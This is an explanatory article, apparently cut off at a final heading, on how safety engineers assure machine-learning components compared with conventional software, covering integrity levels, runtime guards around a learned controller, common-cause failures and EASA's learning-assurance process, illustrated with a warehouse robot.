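# How machine-learning algorithms differ from conventional ones, and what the differences mean for safety assurance

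## How conventional software is assured, and what changes when behaviour is learned

Machine learning produces software by having a computer adjust numerical parameters until the program's output matches a set of examples. In conventional software, people write explicit instructions, which they derive from a list of requirements. Engineers now use learned software to find people in camera images, predict when machines will need repair and help steer vehicles. In some of these uses, a wrong output can injure someone.

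Safety engineers have established methods for showing that a *conventional component*, meaning software that people wrote as instructions, is safe enough to use. These methods rely on four properties: the component's behaviour follows from a written specification, its logic reflects known causes, the same input always gives the same output, and engineers can bound its running time. A *learned component*, whose behaviour is determined by its fitted parameters, supposedly has none of the four. Judging whether that is true, and whether it matters, requires some understanding of how a safety argument uses these properties.

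### Hazards, risks and safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its electronics and software doing the right thing at the right time. It matters for a brake applied by a computer, but not for a guard rail, which protects people without electronics or software.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), takes both definitions from the international ISO/IEC Guide 51. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting. The same aircraft, for example, faces different limits in commercial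 and military service. The report cites the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022, which was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person taking one flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

A *safety function* is an action that keeps a machine in a safe state or brings it to one, such as cutting the power to a saw when someone opens the cover. Engineers derive safety functions from hazards. They list the ways in which the machine can hurt someone, ask what has to happen to prevent each, and decide how dependable the prevention has to be. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in industry, grades that dependability in four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a function that the machine needs continuously or often, each level covers a tenfold range of dangerous failures per hour:

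| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,142 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 to 11,416 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,416 to 114,155 years |

For a function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard sets a probability of failure on each demand, from 10⁻¹ at the least strict end of SIL 1 to 10⁻⁵ at the strictest end of SIL 4.

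The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4, though the latter is a loose example because civil aviation has its own scale, from DAL E up to DAL A. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) treats DAL A and SIL 4 as roughly equivalent, at about 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and compares this with the 99% accuracy considered excellent in ordinary machine learning. The two figures have different units, but a rough calculation shows the gap. A network that classifies ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 errors in 36,000 images each hour. Most of those errors would do no harm, but even if only one in a million did, the rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 36 times the limit for SIL 1.

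Failures also differ in their causes. Hardware wears out, and a memory bit can flip by chance. These *random failures* come at unpredictable times, but engineers can measure their rate across many copies of the same part. Software does not wear out, but mistakes in it cause *systematic failures*. If a programmer wrote "less than" where the requirement called for "less than or equal to", every copy of the program fails whenever the input is exactly at the limit and works the rest of the time.

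Nobody can look up the failure rate of a mistake that a programmer has not yet made, so the standards address systematic failures by prescribing development methods. The IET guide describes a SIL as resting on a mapping between levels of risk and engineering judgement about which techniques will control them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes current standards similarly, with the level of risk determining a design level and a set of development rules that become more rigorous as the level rises. A team writing SIL 4 software follows the practices that the profession considers fit for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but does not measure that rate. The link between the practices and the target rests largely on experience and judgement, so the objection that a learned component cannot demonstrate the target rate also applies to conventional software.

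### The V-shaped lifecycle and the safety case

Engineers usually draw the development of safety software as a V. Down the left arm, they go from hazards to system requirements, then to software requirements, a design and finally code. Up the right arm, they test single units of code against the design, then the assembled software against its requirements, and finally the whole system against what its users need. Each level of testing sits opposite the document it is based on. *Verification* means checking that the software meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that the system does what its users need. According to the National Academies, the practical reason for all this documentation is that an error costs far more to fix late in the process than at the requirements stage.

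*Traceability* connects the stages of the V by documenting the links from each hazard to a requirement, from the requirement to the code that meets it, and from the code to a test. An assessor can then find the lines of code that control any hazard, and the reason for any line.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, begin their account of classical assurance with the point that testing alone is not enough. The IET guide explains that a real program has too many possible inputs to test them all. The standards therefore also require analysis and inspection at each step of the design, and they accept structural precautions, such as redundant channels that vote on the output. According to the guide, engineers can accept incomplete testing of a conventional algorithm because its behaviour is predictable across a known range of inputs, so test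 results are also evidence about the untested inputs in between.

The *safety case* gathers all this into one structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, as quoted in NCC Group's slides on nuclear assurance (2026), defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim, and engineers record those grounds in the safety case. Practice varies by industry. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, says that the case for a computer-based system in the British civil nuclear sector has two parts. One shows that the developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. The other is an independent assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

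### A warehouse robot

A robot carries goods through a warehouse where people also walk. It moves at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.3 s to react, and brakes at 1.5 m/s². It covers 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m while it reacts. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 2.25/3 = 0.75 m, so the robot stops in 1.2 m in total. The hazard is a collision with a person, and the safety function is to stop before one happens.

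The conventional design uses a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. The robot stops for anything the scanner detects within 1.2 m plus a margin, which allows for measurement error and for people who step towards the robot. Traceability is easy. The hazard leads to a requirement to stop for any object inside this limit, a few lines of code implement the requirement by comparing each measured distance with the limit, and engineers test the code by placing objects just inside and just outside it. If the robot needs to run at 2 m/s, the same formula gives 0.6 + 1.33 = 1.93 m, and it is clear which number to change and which tests to repeat. A few tests also provide evidence about distances that weren't tested, because the code only compares two numbers. If the robot stops for an object at 1.0 m and for one at 1.1 m, it will almost certainly stop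 for one at 1.05 m.

The scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, so the robot also halts for every pallet that sticks out into the aisle. In a busy warehouse, it could be stopped for most of the day. In the learned design, a neural network distinguishes people from pallets in camera images, and the robot stops for people and steers slowly round pallets. The stopping distance is still 1.2 m, but whether the robot stops now depends on the network's classification. Classifying a pallet as a person causes an unnecessary stop of a few seconds, but classifying a person as a pallet is a failure of the safety function.

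### How a network learns, and when it stops

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel in the image by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this through several layers. In the robot's network, the last layer gives one number *p* between 0 and 1, which the designers read as a score for "person". The whole formula can be written *p* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the image and *θ* is the set of all the weights, often millions of them.

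Before training, the weights are random and the scores mean nothing. In supervised learning, which would suit this task, people first label a large set of images: *y* = 1 for a person, *y* = 0 for a pallet. The training program then measures how wrong the network is on each image with a *loss*, for example

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

An image of a person that scores 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The program averages the loss over a batch of images, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that average, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

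$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L$$

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times. No one ever states what a person looks like, so it is debatable whether the result has a specification.

A network can *overfit*, which means that it learns incidental details of its training images that do not hold elsewhere. Developers therefore keep some of the labelled images out of training and test the network on those. This helps to catch overfitting, but only for situations that the test images contain. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), an early study of the functional safety standard for road vehicles, warns that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, since these tend to be rare. In the warehouse, such a case might be a worker crouching behind a pallet or lying on the floor.

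The designers also have to choose the score at which the robot stops. At a threshold of 0.5, it stops when "person" is the more likely answer, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 makes it miss fewer people but stop for more pallets. Adelard notes that developers can tune many classifiers this way to favour the safe kind of error. Lowering the threshold helps, but at 0.1 the robot still won't stop for a person who scores 0.02.

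Once the team is satisfied, it saves the weights and stops changing them. The result is a *frozen model*, and the robot uses the same formula and the same numbers from then on. The alternative is *continuous learning*, in which the system keeps adjusting its weights using the images it processes in service. This would let the robot adapt to new packaging or winter light, but the safety case could be out of date within days. Adelard points out that the safety case would have to show that every possible future change is safe. It considers this infeasible for most systems and assumes frozen models in nearly all of its report. The IET guide reaches the same conclusion from the standards, which require an impact assessment and fresh verification before a modified system returns to operation. A system that modifies itself while running skips these checks, so the frozen model is the serious candidate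 for safety work.

Freezing the model does not protect it from changes in the warehouse. If the staff get new uniforms, the camera starts to deliver images unlike those in the training set, a mismatch that engineers call *distribution shift*. The usual remedy is to collect new images and retrain, which can change every weight at once. Adelard observes that a change made to fix one error alters the component's behaviour across all inputs, may well introduce new errors, and means repeating all the testing. Changing 1.2 m to 1.93 m in the laser rule left the engineer with far less to redo.

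### Four alleged differences

Engineers tend to contrast conventional and machine-learning software using pairs of opposites: specified or learned, causal or correlational, deterministic or probabilistic, known or unknown complexity. The four pairs rarely appear together, and they do not all come from the same people.

The IET guide has a chapter on how conventional and AI algorithms differ. Former safety regulators and people from consultancies, defence, air traffic control and manufacturing wrote the guide, and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory paid for it. It is meant to be used alongside IEC 61508 and similar standards, and it warns that following it alone may not satisfy the law. It organises its advice under ten "pillars of assurance", from hazard analysis to legal and ethical questions. For learned components that cannot meet the existing standards, it gives a sequence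 of fallbacks from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024. Developers should first apply the existing standards to whatever parts of the system allow it. Where that fails, they should find equivalent safety principles and argue for the equivalence. If that also fails, they should keep the AI away from anything that affects safety.

The guide's chapter on algorithms mainly argues that engineers can predict how a conventional algorithm will behave across its known inputs, and can trace it back to a requirement that controls a dangerous state. With a learned algorithm, according to the guide, they cannot trace it to such a requirement, and often they cannot predict its behaviour either. The chapter does not contrast causes with correlations or discuss running costs. The guide is not reliable on every technical detail. For example, it attributes overfitting to too much data, when the usual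 cause is too little data for the size of the model.

The first distinction, between specified and learned behaviour, has the widest support. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* distinguished a "programmed component" from an "ML component" in 2017, and Adelard treats dependence on data as a key property that sets AI apart from conventional systems. An earlier summary, IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, goes further and says that AI systems offer no defined model to interrogate. That is literally wrong for a frozen network, since anyone with the file can read every weight, but the file contains no description that an engineer could check against a requirement.

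*AI + Safety* (Agrell, Hafver and Pedersen, 2018), a paper from DNV, which certifies ships and industrial plant, argues for combining causal models with data-driven ones. Severe accidents are too rare to supply much data, but causal and physical knowledge lets engineers learn about them before they happen. *Machine learning validation challenge how to overcome the black box criticism*, a blog post from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, adds that people who do not know what lies behind a correlation cannot know what would break it. In the warehouse, the stopping-distance formula *v*²/2*a* holds wherever the brakes deliver their 1.5 m/s². The network, however, may have learned to find people by their high-visibility jackets, a correlation that fails when someone is not wearing one. The argument for combining the two kinds of model is weaker than a claim that learned algorithms can only ever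 track correlations.

The sources disagree about determinism. The IET guide says that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving deterministic operation and that AI outputs are "derived probabilistically". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* says that software of this kind needs new methods of safety analysis and should not count as "classical" software. But Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that a neural network can give the same output whenever it gets the same input, and they attribute the randomness mainly to training. The sources disagree partly because "deterministic" has several senses.

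The fourth pair is the hardest to attribute to a source. The conventional half is standard practice, since coding rules for safety software commonly forbid recursion and dynamic memory allocation so that engineers can bound the time and memory a program needs. For the learned half, safety authors do call these systems complex, but they tend not to mean that the running time is unknown. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) is about the complexity of the model and of the task, and the IET guide means that the mapping from inputs to outputs is too intricate to predict.

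| Alleged difference | Conventional component | Learned component | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of behaviour | Specified: people derive it from requirements | Learned: training derives it from data | *An Analysis of ISO 26262*; IET; Adelard |
| Basis of the logic | Causal: it reflects known mechanisms | Correlational: it reflects patterns in the data | Agrell and colleagues; RSSB |
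| Relation of output to input | Deterministic | Probabilistic | IET; *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*; disputed for frozen networks by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues |
| Computational complexity | Known: engineers can bound time and memory | Unknown | Common in general contrasts; the safety sources above mean other kinds of complexity |

Each row is a claim that still has to be tested, and one can be true while another is false. For example, a frozen network could be fully deterministic and still have no specification to check it against.

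## The view that the safety claim should rest on conventional components

Some safety engineers accept a learned component as long as the safety case does not depend on it. They would let the warehouse robot's network choose a path and steer round pallets, provided a simpler component that people specified and can analyse prevents collisions. The safety case would then hold even if the network were always wrong, and nobody would have to establish how well it recognises people.

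### Reasons for not relying on the learned component

Long before neural networks became common, David Parnas, a Canadian pioneer of software engineering, objected to heuristic programs, which are built from rules of thumb that usually work. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), written after he resigned from a Pentagon panel on missile defence, he said that programmers develop them by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they find a case that the old rules handle badly, and end up with a program whose behaviour they understand poorly. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he concluded that people should not accept the risk of devices that use heuristics to appear intelligent.

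Retraining a network is similar, since fixing one kind of mistake can introduce others. But an image recogniser made of 400 hand-written rules of thumb would also fail Parnas's test, because someone has to understand the software well enough to show that it is correct. In practice, this means that a guard has to be simple.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose designing systems around this distrust. In their 2024 paper, they argue that classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which is infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned parts and surround them with layers of simpler systems, some built from conventional components with strong assurance. Their later paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), adds that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than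 everyday ones, and that everyday assurance methods do not scale to that level.

Adelard takes much the same position, though Bloomfield co-founded it, so its agreement counts for less than an independent opinion would. It judges that, for all but the simplest applications, a learned component currently cannot be as reliable as conventional software, partly because the training data has to serve as the specification, and partly because nobody can list the inputs that will make the component fail, so engineers have to treat its failures as if they were random. It recommends justifying the whole system around the component, including the people who operate it.

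A nuclear operator could rest the safety claim on conventional components by showing that no failure of the AI can cause a hazard, for instance because a mechanical stop prevents a valve from opening too far. Adelard points out that the same argument would work for a random number generator, so the operator also has to show that the AI is worth having. If failures can cause a hazard, the operator can rely on other components or on people to catch them. Adelard also allows a trade-off in which the AI introduces some risk but removes a larger one, provided the total is as low as reasonably practicable, the usual test in British safety law. This departs from the strict view, because part of the remaining risk comes from the learned component.

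### What IEC 61508 recommends about AI

The main functional safety standard, IEC 61508, supports the strict view less than it can seem to. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), for example, reads it as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above, but the standard's actual wording is narrower. The paper finds the same rigidity in the standards for trains, machinery and the process industry that are derived from IEC 61508.

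The recommendation is in a row titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", in a table on software architecture in Part 3 of the 2010 edition. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives the grade as NR, "not recommended", at SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it. A team may still use a technique graded NR if it documents its reasons and the assessor agrees.

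Braband and Schäbe quote the description of the technique in Part 7 of the standard. It covers AI that forecasts faults, corrects them, and supports maintenance and supervision. It assumes that the system's rules can come directly from the specification and that people can check them against it. This description fits the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied hand-written rules, much better than a trained network. The next row of the table gives the same grade to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the standard discourages AI as a reaction to faults in the control system because that would make the system unpredictable. They consider AI that is part of the control function from the start a different case.

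Their reading fits the row's title, but it is little help to someone who wants a network to control the brakes, because the rest of the standard still applies. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose inner workings engineers cannot analyse. He adds that the standard methods can verify most older AI based on explicit logic. The ordinary requirements for analysis and traceability would therefore remain an obstacle for a network even if row 5 were deleted.

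On the Copenhagen Metro, the functions that keep trains apart and control their speed are SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railways do not currently use AI in such functions because its typical accuracy of 80–99% falls short of what these levels require.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO and IEC treat the subject in more detail in technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged under the same title (2024). According to an annex, row 5 of the IEC 61508 table is under review for future editions.

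TR 5469 classifies an application by what the AI does and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The usage levels describe what it does, and the warehouse offers an example of each:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides whether the robot stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network warns that the scanner's window looks dirty |
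| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool helps to write the stopping code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network steers, which changes how often the guard has to stop the robot |
| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated so that it cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer counts stock |

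A technology is Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing standards. It is Class II if it falls short of those standards but additional methods can make up the difference, and Class III if no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One component can contain technologies of different classes. For example, the C++ library that multiplies a network's weights may be Class I, while the trained model that uses it is more likely to be Class II or III.

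Together, the two scales favour keeping AI out of the safety function, but they set stricter requirements than many designs that follow this approach meet. A Class III component has no accepted methods at any level from A1 to C. The existing standards cover every class only at level D, which is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service. Moving the warehouse network out of the safety function brings it from A1 to C, because its steering still affects how often the guard has to act. Its developers would still have to argue that it belongs in Class II, or else segregate it so thoroughly that it could no longer steer the robot.

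None of this is binding yet. Ladkin explains that a technical report contains guidance and no requirements, although courts may still treat it as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. In April 2026 it was at committee draft, a stage when national standards bodies comment on the text and can still have it changed.

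Ladkin also objects to TR 5469's description of an AI system as a store of knowledge that conventional software consults, for example to get a prediction. In NASA's experimental NF-15B aircraft, by contrast, a neural network read the same sensors as the conventional flight controller and modified the controller's commands on their way to the control surfaces. A guard for this kind of design has to check the command that reaches the machine, because a guard that checked only the conventional controller would miss the network's changes.

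### A learned controller with a conventional guard

The usual architecture combines a learned controller, a runtime monitor, a switch and a simple fallback controller. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s under the name Simplex, to protect systems from complicated software of any kind. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, in which a simpler controller based on the control laws of the older 747 backs up a sophisticated one. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to aircraft in general, applies the same idea under the name run-time assurance.

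In the robot, the four parts would repeat the same cycle ten times a second:

1. The learned controller looks at the camera images and proposes a speed and a direction.
2. The monitor reads the laser scanner and works out whether the robot could still stop in time if it followed the proposal until the next check.
3. If it could, the switch passes the proposal to the motors.
4. If it could not, the switch ignores the proposal and hands control to the fallback, which applies the brakes.

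The monitor's calculation is the stopping formula from before, with 0.1 s added to the reaction time because the robot may travel that long before the next check. It accepts a speed *v* only if the distance *d* to the nearest object satisfies

$$d \;\ge\; v\,(0.3 + 0.1) + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.5} + m$$

where *m* is the margin for measurement error and for people who step forward. At 1.5 m/s, this requires 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 m plus the margin.

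The safety argument is by induction. Call a state recoverable if the fallback can bring the robot to a halt from there without hitting anyone. The robot starts at rest, which is recoverable. In each cycle, the monitor accepts a proposal only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the current state is still recoverable. The robot therefore never leaves the recoverable states, whatever the learned controller proposes. The argument does not depend on the network's weights or training data, so the team can retrain the network every week without revising this part of the safety case.

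The argument depends on the scanner, the switch and the brakes. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.0 m/s², the robot needs 0.6 + 1.125 = 1.73 m to stop, and the monitor will allow speeds from which it cannot stop in time. Engineers can at least write down and test each of these assumptions, which is much harder to do for the assumptions about people implicit in a network.

The monitor described here checks behaviour. Adelard has less confidence in monitors that check whether the inputs are within the operating domain, and in monitors that watch the network's internal state for signs of uncertainty. Software that recognises unfamiliar images usually has to learn from the training data what a familiar image is, so it is difficult to assure for the same reasons as the network. A network's confidence score is a poor basis for a reliability calculation, because it is not the probability that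 the answer is right.

Braking is an easy fallback because a stationary robot is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and many industrial processes cannot shut down without creating another hazard. Adelard thinks a conventional backup will usually be impossible, because the AI is there to do something conventional software can't, and expects control to pass to a human instead. People are unreliable in this role. Ladkin mentions at least two fatal accidents in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle (a crossing truck in one case and a metal guardrail in the other) and the driver did not react. A human fallback therefore needs its own evidence that the person will notice the problem and act in time.

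### When the detector and the guard miss the same person

Suppose that the robot has two lines of defence. The network should stop it for people, and the laser guard should stop it if the network does not. The network misses 1 in 1,000 people who step into the robot's path, and the guard misses 1 in 10,000. The probability that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{guard misses}) \times P(\text{network misses, given that the guard misses})$$

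If the misses are independent, the last factor is the network's usual 1 in 1,000, and the result is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million. If the network instead misses 10% of the people whom the guard misses, the result is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times worse, even though each component is as reliable as before when tested alone.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning that one circumstance defeats several protections together. A worker lying on the floor may be below the plane that the laser scans, and the training images rarely show people in that position. A matt black coat reflects little laser light and is hard for a camera to pick out in a dark aisle.

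If five people an hour stepped in front of the robot, these figures would give 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with independence, which is within SIL 2, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ without it, which is five times the limit for SIL 1. The guard's overall record would also be misleading, because the guard only has to act on the 1 in 1,000 people the network misses, and these include the difficult cases. With the correlated figures, the guard misses only 0.01% of people overall but fails on 10⁻⁵/10⁻³ = 1% of those the network misses.

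Experimental evidence counts against assuming independent failures even in conventional software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers or teams write separate versions of one program from the same requirements, and ran a million tests on each. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, apparently because some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody. To reduce this overlap, designers use different kinds of sensor, separate computers and different methods. TR 5469 allows a monitor to be a conventional component or another AI, and for an AI monitor it calls for diversity in both the training data and the algorithm.

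Sometimes a team removes the diversity. On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ladkin, the car's sensors had detected her, but its classification of her kept changing during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system supplied by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, in favour of its own, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

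The cautious way to handle dependence is to claim no credit for the network. The network and the guard cannot both miss a person more often than the guard alone does, so 1 in 10,000 is a safe upper bound on how often both miss, however closely their failures are related. The safety claim then rests on the guard, the conventional component, which would have to be much more reliable to support it. With five demands an hour, a guard that misses 1 in 10,000 allows 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, fifty times the limit for SIL 1. To reach SIL 2 on its own, the guard could miss no more than about 1 person in 5 million.

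### Guards that need to recognise what they see

The main objection is that a conventional guard often cannot keep a system both safe and useful. The robot's guard relies on the laser scanner, which cannot tell people from pallets. If the guard stops the robot for everything, the robot is as useless as it was before. To stop it only for people, the guard has to recognise them, which requires the kind of learned component it is supposed to guard against. Adelard makes the more general point that if a conventional system could work out the correct output for every input, people would use that system instead of the AI.

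The best reply is that a guard only has to reject dangerous outputs, which can be much easier than finding the correct one. The robot's monitor compares the robot's speed with the distance available for stopping, without identifying the object ahead. A lower speed needs less distance. If 0.5 m remains between the robot and a pallet after subtracting the margin, solving the inequality for *v* gives a permitted speed of 0.76 m/s. The robot can therefore drive round the pallet at half speed instead of halting in front of it. If the network has mistaken a crouching worker for a pallet, the robot approaches at the same speed and can still stop in the space available. The robot loses a little over a second for every 2 m travelled at this speed, and the safety argument still does not rely on the network.

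This works for the robot because it is slow. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 64 m to stop, not counting reaction time, and on an ordinary road there is nearly always something harmless within that distance. Slowing down for every such object would make the car unusable. Adelard describes this as a general trade-off, in which tighter limits make a system easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using AI.

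Some applications avoid the trade-off because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. An AI might propose a thousand designs for a part, or a sequence of operations for a plant, and conventional software can simulate each proposal before anyone acts on it. Adelard notes that the AI could then fail most of the time and still be worth using, as long as the check is reliable. Other applications can make the guard's task easier by simplifying the surroundings. A warehouse could reserve some aisles for robots and fit the gate with an interlock that cuts their power when someone enters, so that the guard only has to detect an open gate.

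None of these solutions covers a car in city traffic, where the guard has to detect cyclists and pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for many such systems are difficult to build without using machine learning to perceive the surroundings, and they describe a spectrum between guarding learned components and assuring them directly. Where a guard needs learned perception, they propose ways to trust it less, such as using several different perception systems or dividing the operating domain into small parts with simpler conditions. Some of the safety claim then still rests on a trained model, and the engineers need evidence about that model.

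## The view that the trained model itself can be assured

Because a frozen network does not change, engineers can give it a version number, test it for as long as they like and install the same copy in every robot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a group at the University of York, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE conclude that engineers can assure it much as they would any other part, provided they adapt the development process to the way a network learns.

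Proponents of this view argue from conventional assurance, in which assessors accept SIL 4 software because of the practices its developers followed, without measuring its failure rate. If a good process can justify trust in code, a good process for collecting data, training and testing might justify trust in a network. Requirements can state how often a detector may miss a person, in what conditions, and what data the developers must use, even though they cannot describe what a person looks like. This approach could also cover a car in city traffic, where a simple guard is not enough.

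### EASA's learning assurance

EASA describes a process it calls *learning assurance* in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. The rest of the aircraft keeps the usual V-shaped lifecycle, but the learned component follows a W made of two Vs. The first V runs from requirements through data and training to a verified model. The second turns that model into software for the aircraft and tests it there.

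The developers begin with requirements, as they would for conventional code. They then define the component's operating domain as a list of parameters with ranges, which for a camera might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. This domain can be narrower than that of the whole system. A robot might work day and night but use its network only above a certain light level. The developers also write requirements for the data, such as where it comes from, how accurate the labels must be and how independent the test data must be of the training data. If new requirements emerge later, such as during training, the developers refer them back to the people responsible for the safety assessment.

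Next, the developers collect and label the data and divide it into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the model, and the test set to check the result. EASA expects the data to be *complete*, so that it covers the whole operating domain, and *representative*, so that it has the same distribution as the inputs the component will meet in use. Developers can check completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. With three light levels, three distances, four postures and three kinds of clothing, the robot's domain has 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 boxes. A month of ordinary recordings might contain no examples of someone lying down in dark clothes and dim light.

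Counting boxes only helps with parameters that somebody has listed. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background in an image, and that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement.

Before training, the developers record the network's architecture, its loss function, how they will set the initial weights and what performance they expect. They also confirm that the model will not go on learning in service. EASA then requires a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model could do in service than it did on its training data. One classical bound uses the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family could label in every possible way. With *N* training examples, the gap *G* between the two error rates satisfies

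$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Suppose that the robot's network has a VC dimension of 1 million, which is low for a network with millions of weights, and that the team has 10 million training images. With *δ* = 0.01, the gap could be as large as 0.55. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images would have a guarantee of misclassifying no more than 56% in service, which is useless. Bringing the gap down to one percentage point would take more than 100 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and suggests that developers could for now obtain a bound from a large test set instead.

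Developers start verification with the test set, but they also check the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. To check the algorithm, they can retrain with some of the data replaced, or from different random weights, and see how much the resulting model changes. To check the trained model, they add disturbances such as sensor noise to its inputs. They also test it with bad weather, inputs from outside the operating domain and inputs designed to fool it. If the model does badly and they change the data or the training in response, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

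The developers then convert the frozen model for the processor that will run it. To save memory and time, they may remove weights that contribute little, or store each weight with fewer digits. Either change can alter the outputs, so EASA requires the developers to assess the effect. They also set limits on running time, memory, and how much the converted model may differ from the original.

Engineers use the test set again at this stage to verify the converted model. They should also run the model on the actual hardware in the complete system. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, draws on the draft industry standard to explain that tests of the separate software and hardware items cannot establish that the installed model still behaves like the trained one, so engineers have to check this after integration.

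### The process applied to the robot

For the robot's camera detector, the process might produce these three entries, among many others:

- Requirement: in light of at least 50 lux, the detector shall report a person 2 m ahead in the robot's path in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters, and in at least 99 of 100 when the person is crouching or lying down.
- Data requirement: the test set shall contain 10,000 encounters from ordinary shifts and 300 staged encounters with people crouching or lying down, all from warehouses that supplied no training or validation images.
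- Verification result: on the robot's own processor, the converted model missed 4 people in the 10,000 ordinary encounters and none in the 300 staged ones.

The 2 m is the 1.35 m the robot needs to stop from full speed, as calculated earlier, plus a margin of 0.65 m. The staged encounters are needed because representative data contains so few people on the floor that a detector could miss all of them and still pass.

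The result supports the requirement. A detector that missed 1 person in 1,000 would miss ten on average in a test of this size, and four or fewer only about 3% of the time. In the staged test, a detector that missed 1 in 100 would have about a 5% chance of missing nobody. Both calculations assume separate encounters, so thirty frames of the same worker count as one encounter.

An assessor could reasonably accept this evidence, but EASA sets no general miss rate. Developers must define and justify the acceptable levels for their own application.

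### AMLAS and the specification for road vehicles

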